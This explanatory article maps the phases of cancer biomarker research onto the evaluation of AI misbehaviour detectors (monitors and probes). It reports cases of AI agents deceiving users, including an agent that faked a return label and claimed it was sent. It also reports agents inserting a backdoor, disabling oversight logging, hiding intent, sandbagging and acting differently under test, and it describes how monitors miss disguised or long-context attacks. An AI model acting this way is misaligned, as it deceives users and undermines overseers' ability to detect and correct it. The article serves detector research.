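# Phased development of detectors for deceptive or dangerous AI behaviour

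## What a misbehaviour detector is and how its accuracy is measured

A misbehaviour detector is any method that scores an AI model's behaviour for signs of deception or danger. The monitored models are mostly large language models and, increasingly, *agents*, which are language models that use software tools to run code, send email or change files over many steps. There are two kinds of detector. A *black-box monitor*, usually a second language model, reads what the monitored model writes and does. A *probe* is a small classifier that works on the monitored model's internal computations. Some developers already run both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a three-layer system, with probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer in the middle and an investigative agent at the top.

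Many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and their efficacy and limits remain poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Medicine has long had a similar problem with *biomarkers*, which are measurable features of the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that indicate whether a disease is present. A biomarker can distinguish known cancer patients from healthy volunteers and still be useless for screening the public, so cancer researchers study candidates in five phases, from discovery to a trial of whether screening saves lives. Using an adapted version of these phases for AI detectors is not an established standard.

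### The behaviours to detect

Strategic deception is probably the hardest misbehaviour to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest errors and hallucinations, in which a model confidently makes things up. A model that deceives strategically may have a goal that its developers did not intend, and may cooperate for as long as that keeps the goal hidden, which researchers call *scheming*.

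*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested black-box monitors on sabotage by giving agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. In one example, an agent added storage to a cloud system, as asked, but also inserted a backdoor with administrator rights. In another, an agent assigned to modify the code that runs a language model also switched off the oversight logging.

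A model can take unauthorised actions without having a secret goal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists agents that bypass an explicit denial, attack infrastructure outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In misuse, the danger comes from the user, and the model may be entirely candid while it helps with a cyberattack. A detector can sometimes identify misuse from the user's request alone, but that request would be little help in detecting scheming. Deciding which examples belong in each category requires a separate procedure.

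A developer who looks only at what a model visibly does can miss deception. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. In one run the agent told the user so. In another it wrote its own "return label" text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run received the higher score for task completion. Across nine recent models given everyday tasks with some source of pressure built in, the share of runs that a language-model judge found deceptive ranged from zero (Claude Opus 5) to about 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), excluding runs it could not decide.

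Comparing the report with the tool log could at least have exposed that lie. Strategic deception may leave no such trace. A model could feign helpfulness in testing and act differently after release, or deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, so Smith and colleagues see value in detectors that do not necessarily need behavioural evidence. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes an OpenAI study of whether six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes analysed from real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It isn't clear which way this biases test results, because OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable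 tests.

Training away the visible misbehaviour is also risky. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the models to hide their intent. A developer who stops seeing bad behaviour therefore can't easily tell whether it has ended or is hidden. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (whether a model has the goals its makers intended) to prevent harm, and it also relies on containment and monitoring.

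### What each family reads, returns and costs

A black-box monitor reads a *transcript*, the ordered record of a run, which includes the user's messages, the model's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a language model together with the prompt that instructs it, so a new prompt makes a new monitor even if the language model is the same. The monitor writes out some reasoning and ends with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it gives no valid score, for instance because it refuses the task, the researchers record a 5.

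Monitors also differ in whether they see the *chain of thought*, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Storf and colleagues remove it, arguing that written reasoning does not always match what drove the decision, that training can make it illegible, and that future models may not write any. Removing it probably makes misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final outputs in almost every setting it tested. Larger monitors generally did better, as did reasoning monitors that used more computation on each transcript.

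A later test suggests the opposite. Exame reports that AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review logs of a simulation in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the action log, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI published the comparison without the number of logs or an explanation, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The result does suggest that plausible reasoning can stop a monitor from raising an alarm. Any of this text may also be useful only temporarily. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

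Using a second language model to monitor everything the first one does is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it could double the cost of the service if the two models are about equally capable.

A probe avoids nearly all of that cost, because it reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the model's *activations*. The simplest probe holds a list of weights $w$, as long as the list of activations $x_j$ at token $j$, and averages the product of the two over all $n$ tokens:

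$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Training the probe means finding the $w$ that best separates examples with known labels. The probe outputs only a number, so a human reviewer has no reasoning to check. Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as good at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks as Gemini models prompted to do the same, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

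Running a probe requires access to a model's activations, which developers have but outside customers normally do not. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by running finished transcripts through a different model with openly available weights and probing that model instead. A probe is also fitted to one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training, and further training may change the activations it was fitted to.

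Both families need examples of known misbehaviour, and current models seldom scheme without prompting, so researchers often make the examples. A *model organism* is a model that they have trained to misbehave in a particular way so that they can study it. For example, the model might misbehave only when a certain trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or just showing a conditioned reflex, and whether a detector that catches the reflex would also catch real deception.

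### Measuring accuracy

A *case* is an example with the misbehaviour, and a *control* is an example without it. Suppose two detectors, A and B, score the same 100 cases and 900 controls. The numbers are invented, and each detector has only three possible scores to keep the arithmetic short. The two detectors' scores differ only on the cases.

| Score | Controls (A and B alike) | Cases, detector A | Cases, detector B |
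|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 55 | 10 |
| Medium | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Low | 801 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 100 |

A detector flags an example when its score reaches a chosen *threshold*. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of cases the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of controls it flags. With the threshold at "high", both detectors flag 9 of 900 controls, an FPR of 1%. Detector A has a TPR of 55% and detector B a TPR of 10%. Lowering the threshold to "medium" raises the FPR of both detectors to 11% (99 of 900 controls) and the TPR to 85% for A and 90% for B.

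The right threshold depends on the purpose. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI tunes its bottom layer of probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, because a more resource-intensive reviewer checks whatever they flag.

A *ROC curve* (for receiver operating characteristic) plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. For A, the curve runs from the origin through (1%, 55%) and (11%, 85%) to (100%, 100%). The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores at random and 1 for one that separates cases from controls perfectly.

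The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a case and a control. A pair counts as 1 if the case scores higher and as 0.5 if the two tie. For detector A, each of the 55 high-scoring cases scores higher than 891 controls and ties with 9, which adds 895.5 to the total. Each of the 30 medium cases adds 846, and each of the 15 low ones adds 400.5. The total is 80,640, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.896. For detector B the sum is 10 × 895.5 + 80 × 846 + 10 × 400.5, which is also 80,640. The two detectors have the same AUROC, but at an FPR of 1% detector A catches more than five times as many cases.

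Most oversight has to operate at that left-hand end of the curve. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare, so they argue that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm human auditors with false alarms. They therefore report a partial AUROC, which counts only the area where the FPR is below 20%. On that measure A does beat B, by 0.150 to 0.132 out of a possible 0.2, though this still understates the gap at an FPR of 1%.

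*Prevalence* is the share of cases in the population on which the detector will be used. It is 10% in the table and 50% in the test set that Storf's team built. Prevalence doesn't affect the TPR or FPR, because each is a share within one group, but it does affect the fraction of alarms that are real. Detector A's ratio of 55 true alarms to 9 false ones would be far worse if prevalence were one in ten thousand.

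Real detectors show the same pattern as the invented ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts, and tested it on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all 37 runs at an FPR of 5%, 56.8% of them at 2%, and only 18.9% (7 runs) at 1%. These rates are not quite comparable with those in the table, because the FPR counts single turns of neutral conversation while the TPR counts whole runs. They are also rough, because only 37 runs contained falsification. Even so, a reader who saw only the AUROC would expect a much better detector than a developer who can accept an FPR of at most 1% would get.

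### From a first result to performance in use

A low TPR at a strict threshold is visible in the original data, but other weaknesses appear only when the data change. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a probe on a one-billion-parameter model. It then tests probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight altered styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, and trains further probes on some of those styles to find out whether the fragility is fundamental or comes from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that deception probes with good early results pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers, even in straightforward scenarios.

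While preparing probes for Google's Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and then tested them on the kinds of input that a public service receives. The simple averaging probe missed about 14% of short cyberattack requests, but 99% of harmful requests placed inside very long prompts made up largely of code. This follows from the formula above, because a short harmful passage hardly moves an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

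The probe they selected for further work averages its scores within short windows of text and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another language model had disguised inside a story. A study confined to short, undisguised prompts would have been correct for those prompts but found none of this, so a developer deciding whether to rely on the probe would still have needed the later studies.

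## The five phases of cancer biomarker development, applied to AI detectors

Cancer researchers have a widely used order for such studies. It came out of the Early Detection Research Network (EDRN), which the US National Cancer Institute started in 2000 to coordinate marker laboratories, stores of blood and tissue, and screening programmes. *Screening* means testing people without symptoms to find tumours while treatment is still likely to work. Feng and Pepe (2020) recall in *Adding Rigor to Biomarker Evaluations* that when the network began, research on early-detection markers was in its infancy compared with research on treatments.

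Researchers already tested drugs in phases, looking for a safe dose in phase 1, a biological effect in phase 2, and a benefit to patients in phase 3. In *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues (2001) proposed five comparable phases for biomarkers, ordered from the weakest evidence to the strongest. They expected researchers to need the results of earlier phases to design later ones.

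According to EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design*, biomarker researchers have widely accepted the five-phase scheme. EDRN is not a neutral judge of this, but others do use the scheme. *Cell-Free DNA Methylation as Blood-Based Biomarkers for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, a literature review, uses the five phases to rate the "maturity level" of published work.

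### The phases in cancer research

In phase 1, researchers look for candidate markers by comparing tumour tissue with other tissue. They might, for example, measure the activity of thousands of genes and rank each gene by how well it separates the two. Pepe and colleagues advise taking the tumour tissue before treatment, because treatment may change the marker. Normal tissue from the same patient makes a good control, since it matches the tumour on everything that varies between people. Among thousands of candidates, some will look good by chance, so the team should repeat the comparison on new specimens. Even a marker that reliably differs between tissues isn't yet a screening test, because taking organ tissue from the general public isn't feasible.

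In phase 2, researchers develop a test that works on something easier to obtain, such as blood or urine. They estimate its TPR and FPR by trying it on patients with established cancer and on people without cancer. They also check that different laboratories get the same result from the same specimen. The choice of controls matters a good deal, because people referred to a surgical clinic who turn out to have benign growths are not typical of the public, and blood donors may not be either.

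Phase 2 cannot show whether a biomarker detects cancer early, because its cancer specimens come from patients who already have the disease. *Cancer biomarker discovery without assumptions about cancer biology* (Baker, 2019) cites a 1969 study in which a protein called CEA almost perfectly separated patients with symptoms of colorectal cancer from people without cancer. But in a 2015 study of blood that people gave before they had symptoms, CEA was a poor predictor of who would develop the disease.

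For phase 3, researchers therefore need blood from before the diagnosis. They collect and store blood from a large group of apparently healthy people. When some of them develop cancer, the researchers compare their stored blood with that of people who remained free of cancer. They use the comparison to measure how accuracy changes with the time before diagnosis and to choose the threshold for a positive test. EDRN calculates that, if 0.5% of a screening population has colon cancer, a study must enrol 20,000 people to obtain 100 cases. It also recommends the stricter PRoBE design, in which laboratories score the specimens without knowing who became ill.

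Pepe and colleagues give the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. The blood samples came from a trial of beta carotene and retinol that was mainly about preventing lung cancer. At an FPR of 5%, PSA had a TPR of roughly 80% at diagnosis, 60% two years before diagnosis and 40% four years before. Because the TPR is lower for earlier tests while the FPR stays the same, a smaller share of the early alarms are real. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 men are two years away from a diagnosis. The test flags 6 of them and about 50 of the other 990, so roughly one alarm in nine is real. If the 10 men are four years away, the test flags 4 of them and the same 50 others, so about one alarm in thirteen is real.

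These figures don't show what the tumours were like two or four years before diagnosis. Some may already have been incurable, and others may have been growing so slowly that finding them early would not have helped the patient.

Phase 4 is the first in which researchers screen people and act on the result. They offer a full diagnostic examination to everyone who tests positive and measure two rates. The detection rate $D$ is the share of all screened people who test positive and have cancer. The false-referral rate $F$ is the share who test positive and do not. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and everyone who tests positive has the examination, then

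$$D = \pi \times \text{TPR}, \qquad F = (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

The researchers can observe $D$, but they can't separate it into $\pi$ and the TPR, because it would be unethical to biopsy people who test negative. A detection rate of 0.4% could mean that 0.5% of people have cancer and the test catches 80% of them, or that 1% have cancer and the test catches 40%. The FPR is easier to estimate. *Development tracks for cancer prevention markers* (Baker, Kramer and Prorok, 2004) points out that cancer is rare enough in a screened population for researchers to estimate the FPR by assuming that everyone without a biopsy is healthy.

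A test that finds many early tumours in phase 4 can still fail to save lives, because treatment may not work on those tumours, people may not attend screening, or false alarms may do too much harm. Screening can also cause *overdiagnosis*, the detection of tumours that would never have caused trouble. Phase 5 is therefore ideally a randomised trial in which researchers offer screening to only one of two groups and compare how long people in each group live. These trials must be very large. Pepe and colleagues calculate that detecting a 20% reduction in deaths from one cancer would require about 650 deaths among the participants. They suggest a "phase 4.5" beforehand, in which researchers use a computer model to combine the results so far and estimate whether screening is likely to help, but they insist that only the trial can settle the question. A trial that finds no benefit doesn't by itself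 show whether the test, the treatment or poor attendance was responsible.

### What each phase would mean for AI detectors

Researchers have already applied the phases to more than blood and tissue tests. *Heuriskance*, a paper on pancreatic cancer, applies them to a strategy that uses electronic health records to identify people at risk. Nobody appears to have published a version for AI detectors. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, groups detection methods by whether they use a model's outputs or its internal states, not by how strong the evidence for each one is. The mapping below fits much better in some rows than in others.

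| Phase | Cancer research | AI counterpart | Where the likeness is close | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour tissue against other tissue | Signals that distinguish a model made to misbehave from a normal one | Cases are easy to obtain, and some candidates look good by chance | A tumour is the disease itself, while a model organism may only imitate the misbehaviour |
| 2 | A blood test on diagnosed patients and people without cancer | TPR and FPR on known cases and controls | The statistics are the same, and so is the danger of unrepresentative controls | A biopsy can usually settle who has cancer, but no such test exists for an intention to deceive |
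| 3 | Blood stored before diagnosis | Scores on transcripts and checkpoints saved before the misbehaviour occurred or came to light | Researchers can measure accuracy at several intervals before the event | Tumours usually take years to grow, while a model may deceive someone within a single run |
| 4 | Screening people and examining the positives | Monitoring live use and investigating the alarms | Cases are rare, and most misses stay hidden | A tumour cannot behave differently during a test |
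| 5 | A randomised trial that counts deaths | Comparing harm with and without the detector and the response to its alarms | An alarm is useful only if the response works | Severe harm may be very rare, and copies of one model are not independent patients |

In phase 1, AI researchers can easily get closely matched controls. The counterpart of normal tissue from the same patient is the same model answering the same question honestly. Without that match, a probe might learn to recognise the topic or the length of the answer instead of the deception. Just as cancer researchers are advised to take tissue before treatment, a developer who finds a misbehaving model should save the checkpoint before training the misbehaviour away, because the training may alter the signal a detector would need.

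Moving from tissue to blood has only a loose parallel in AI detectors. A probe reads activations both in the laboratory and in deployment, so developers don't need a new kind of test. However, a signal found in a model that researchers trained to misbehave may not appear in a model that came to misbehave without their help, just as a protein first noticed in a tumour may not be detectable in blood.

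Phase 2 depends on the labels, so the parallel with cancer biomarkers is better for some misbehaviours than for others. It is usually fairly easy to tell whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack, or whether a claim contradicts the tool log. Strategic deception is much harder to label, because the label depends on what the model was trying to do. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but probably insufficient on their own. A phase 2 result for a scheming detector could therefore be a precise measurement of how well it detects something other than scheming.

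Phase 3 also requires a definition of "before". Within a single run, it could mean the steps leading up to a harmful act. A developer could then draw the PSA curves for an agent with steps in place of years. The curves would show the TPR at the step where the agent switches off the oversight logging, ten steps earlier, and fifty steps earlier, all at the same FPR. *Lead time* is the time from the detector's flag to the misbehaviour or its discovery by other means, and even a few steps might be enough to stop the agent.

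"Before" could also refer to earlier checkpoints, saved before the model began to misbehave. This version of phase 3 is harder to use with probes, because a low score on an old checkpoint might mean only that the probe doesn't work on that checkpoint. The nearest parallel to a growing tumour is probably misbehaviour that continues for months in ordinary use before anyone notices. The developer can then score the old transcripts to find out how much sooner the detector would have flagged it.

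Phase 4 probably matters more for AI than for cancer. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites work arguing that this can make testing uninformative. A patient's PSA level doesn't depend on whether the blood sample is part of a study. Good laboratory results are therefore weaker evidence about live use for an AI detector than for a blood test.

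In phase 4, AI developers have the advantage that reading a transcript is much less invasive than a biopsy. Reviewers can therefore read a random sample of the runs that the detector did not flag, which in principle lets them estimate prevalence and the TPR separately. This works poorly when misbehaviour is very rare. If one run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour and the detector is better than chance, a reviewer would have to read more than 10,000 unflagged runs, on average, to find one missed case. Reviewers will also miss any misbehaviour that is not visible in the transcript.

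In phase 5, the counterpart of overdiagnosis might be an alarm about a model that considers cheating in its written reasoning but then does the task properly. Investigating such alarms takes up reviewers' time and may prevent no harm. Training a model against a detector's alarms might also make its later misbehaviour harder to find, as happened when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning. Medicine has no obvious equivalent, since removing one patient's tumour doesn't make the next patient's harder to find.

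### Whether to follow the order

Pepe and colleagues intended the order of the phases to be flexible. They expected some markers to start in phase 2, and they thought a test that might detect only early-stage cancer could go straight to phase 3. A result from a late phase might also suggest a different marker, which would then have to go through the early phases. AI developers will need the same flexibility. For example, a team that discovers unexplained misbehaviour in its logs has material for phase 3 before it has done any phase 1 work.

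Stuart Baker, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, has a more basic objection: he thinks researchers look for markers in the wrong people. The three-phase scheme he published with Kramer and Prorok in 2004 still began with patients who had symptoms. It then moved to stored specimens from people without symptoms, and finally to a trial of the marker as a trigger for early treatment. In 2009 he proposed using the stored specimens for discovery as well.

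His reason is that a search among patients with symptoms works only if the best early markers are still present when symptoms appear and, by then, outperform the markers of advanced disease. Baker describes two ways this could fail. A marker might be present only briefly, at the start of the changes that lead to cancer, and be gone by diagnosis. Or a useful early marker might persist but add little to a test that already includes CEA, because CEA is so accurate in sick patients that there is almost no room for improvement. The researchers would then discard the early marker and keep CEA, which is poor at prediction.

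Both failures could plausibly occur with AI detectors. An agent's activations might carry a distinctive signal while it plans a deception but no longer carry it by the time it writes the false report. A probe trained only on the words of the report would then miss the signal. A team that keeps whichever probe best recognises blatant lies may also discard one that is worse at recognising them but gives an earlier warning.

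Pharma IQ's *Evaluating Biomarkers for Cancer Screening* sets out the 2009 pipeline with suggested sample sizes. Researchers first discover a marker in 200 stored specimens, half of them from people who later developed cancer, and evaluate it in 180 others. Next they introduce the new test at several screening centres and count *interval cancers*, which are cancers that cause symptoms between screenings. At each centre they divide the change in the share of people with interval cancers by the change in the share who receive the test, then average the results over the centres. If interval cancers fell from 0.30% to 0.24% while use of the test rose from zero to 60%, the estimate would be one fewer interval cancer for every 1,000 people tested. The pipeline ends, as Pepe's does, with a randomised trial that counts deaths, typically with 50,000 to 100,000 participants.

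Baker reports that most investigators rejected using stored specimens for discovery because they thought it wasted precious material. He replies that they also waste it by testing poor markers found in sick patients. Pepe and two of her original co-authors had already moved some way towards his position in 2008. They explained that phase 2 had served partly to persuade the owners of specimen stores to part with their samples. Where specimens from before diagnosis were readily available, they now advised researchers to skip phase 2 and use those specimens for discovery. The two sides now seem to largely agree on this point. Etzioni, the second author of the 2001 paper, wrote *Prediagnostic evaluation of multicancer detection tests* with Baker. They call a study of specimens from before diagnosis a key stage in evaluating the new blood tests for many cancers at once.

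The argument for starting with early records is stronger for AI in one respect, because a developer can score the same transcript any number of times, whereas a laboratory uses up blood by testing it. But a team that keeps adjusting its detector until it does well on one collection of transcripts will overestimate the detector's accuracy, and will need a new collection to measure it properly.

Baker's later "double dip" design allows for this. Researchers begin with sick patients, as most prefer to, and test the resulting marker on stored specimens. If it fails, they use the same specimens to discover a better marker and test that one on a second stored collection. In one version, each test needs only 12 cases and 740 controls, and the marker passes if it flags at least 9 of the cases and none of the controls. This keeps the study small but gives only a very rough estimate of the TPR. It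 limits the FPR to about 0.5%, which would still be too high for many AI monitors. If one run in 10,000 involved misbehaviour, a detector with that FPR would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Finding 12 convincing cases of spontaneous scheming would also be difficult, so most developers will probably have to start with model organisms for that misbehaviour, whether or not they accept Baker's argument.

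Cancer researchers are also debating whether the last phase takes too long. *Revisiting the Standard Blueprint for Biomarker Development* (2022) describes a rush to market new blood tests while the evidence for population screening is still at an early stage. It reports growing interest in trials with quicker endpoints than death, but treats how to use them without losing rigour as an unresolved question. *Designing Rigorous and Efficient Clinical Utility Studies for Early Detection Biomarkers* (2024) also acknowledges that mortality trials are long and expensive, but maintains that a marker must lead to actions that improve patients' outcomes before it enters routine care.

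Quicker endpoints can mislead. Baker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which calcium supplements reduced the recurrence of adenomas, benign growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In another trial, calcium had no effect on how fast cells multiplied in the lining of the rectum. Researchers who used cell growth as a stand-in for adenomas would have concluded that calcium did nothing. AI developers will be tempted by similar shortcuts because they may replace the monitored model before a long trial could finish. For instance, they could count unauthorised actions that get past the monitor, which would be much faster than waiting for serious harm. They would still need evidence that reducing these actions also reduces serious harm.

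## Deciding which cases count as deceptive or dangerous

All five phases depend on a *reference standard*, a procedure for deciding whether each example is a case or a control without using the detector under study. Developers need its labels to train a probe in phase 1 and to calculate the TPR and FPR in phases 2 and 3. Reviewers use it to decide which alarms are real in phase 4 and which incidents count as harm in phase 5. If the standard is systematically wrong, collecting more examples won't correct the results.

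The standard for cancer is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue itself and doesn't need to know the result of the blood test. AI deception has no similar standard, because a labeller has to know what the model believed and was trying to do, and a transcript shows neither directly.

Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing models with animals. An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often guess the third. An animal's desires are fairly predictable (food, safety, mates), so its actions are good evidence of what it believes. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. A chatbot without tools also takes few actions other than talking. If it makes a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, researchers can't easily tell which statement it believes.

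### Why intent is hard to label

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden could be trying to mislead its owner or whining out of habit. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

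Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. They guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but think finding out would take further investigation. A researcher could, for instance, tell the model that there is no monitor and see whether it starts to mention nationality. Labellers who have only the summaries can't run that test, so they can't tell whether a detector of strategic deception should flag them.

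Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of how often models lie, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) casts the model as a secret service agent who is keeping quiet about a security incident. When the President asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But the model also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story, and an author whose character lies is not trying to deceive the reader.

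Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have suggested that the prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show that the models recognised this while they were answering them. Still, a probe trained on such examples might learn to detect acting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that existing probes often fail when a model adopts a character with false beliefs, and that they respond to concepts that merely correlate with lying.

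A prompt can also change what a model believes, although researchers often establish a belief in a neutral conversation and assume that the model still holds it under another prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen, and stopped only after long questioning with convincing evidence or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", a simple request to stop role-playing was enough. The researchers conclude that the first prompt really did change Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its answer was an honest mistake, but a labeller who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would have recorded it as a lie.

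That conclusion is open to doubt, because a model that was only following instructions might also drop a role the developer had described as pretence and keep one the developer had stated as fact. But on either explanation, the answer is a poor example of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues discuss five possible workarounds. The simplest is to train a detector on easy examples and hope that it generalises. It might, but nobody could confirm this without some real cases of strategic deception, and a developer would want confirmation before pausing a product because of an alarm.

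Labels can also come from a model's chain of thought. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But a labeller would record any unwritten deception as honest. Every case labelled deceptive would also contain openly deceptive language, so a detector could do well by recognising that language and still miss a model that did not write its plan down.

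A researcher could instead train a known belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Fine-tuning reliably changes what a model does, but the researcher would still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is the original problem. The check becomes harder if the training also teaches the model to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying misbehaviour in realistic tasks, and they think detecting known falsehoods instead of intent may be promising.

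### Knowing falsehoods

Detecting falsehoods has become the main reply to their argument. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set out to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model asserts but believes to be false. The model's purpose doesn't matter, nor does whether the statement is actually true. Misleading statements don't count if the model believes them. The loan model's harsh summaries might therefore not count, because they might contain nothing that it believed to be false.

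This removes intent from the definition but keeps belief. Smith and colleagues had already pointed out that their three problems would therefore still apply, because a model can produce a falsehood by reflex, say it in character, or come to believe it because of the prompt. How serious these problems are depends on how the labeller establishes what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence.

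*Contextual evidence* is a clear statement of the fact earlier in the transcript. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, and the agent might then tell the user that it passed. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because a second reviewer can check it against the same transcript.

*Neutral elicitation* compares what the model says under pressure with what it says without it. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if it chose the same letter every time. They then showed it an answer key that gave a different letter. If the model switched without mentioning the key, they counted its answer as deceptive. The Qwen example suggests that this label may be wrong, because an answer key is fairly good evidence about the right answer and the model may sincerely have changed its mind.

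*Training-instilled belief* is inferred from what the model must have learned. A model that does well on ordinary text presumably believes widely known facts, and a model organism may have had to adopt a hidden goal to reproduce its training examples. This inference is valid only if the model could not have learned the same responses as a reflex.

A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if evidence in the context establishes that the model believes its statement is false, and *introspective* otherwise. Anyone who has the transcript can label a contextual falsehood, and the label stays the same whichever model reads the transcript. Labelling an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the particular model, because two models could deny having a hidden goal in identical words when only one of them is lying.

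Contextual examples are much easier to collect, so Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts with contextual labels. They report that the probes also worked on most of their introspective tests. But a scheming model would have to lie about its own goals, and those lies are introspective. A developer who wants to know whether a detector catches them therefore needs introspective labels, which are harder to obtain.

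### Checking what model organisms believe

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, tried to produce introspective cases with better evidence of what the model believes. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and it requires the model to know this in the conversation where it lies. A model that researchers have trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour.

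Most earlier model organisms did not offer enough evidence of this. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families with openly available weights. For three, including models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password, the original researchers had checked only that the behaviour appeared. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang and others at Anthropic similarly concede that a password-locked model's wrong answers are less clearly lies.

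Another three families of models had passed tests that a model might also pass by learning an association. One of these models gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data, but it could have learned to produce suitable hints without holding any belief about a secret. The best evidence was for models that assume the user is male, or female, and deny knowing the user's gender. Their makers had tested them on prompts where gender mattered but the question did not mention it. Even so, when Cooney and colleagues ran new tests of this kind, an earlier "female" version assumed that the user was male 23% of the time.

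The underlying model was often a problem too, because researchers had built many of these organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Without any special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours it did not have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. When a model describes itself this unreliably, its false denials may be errors rather than lies.

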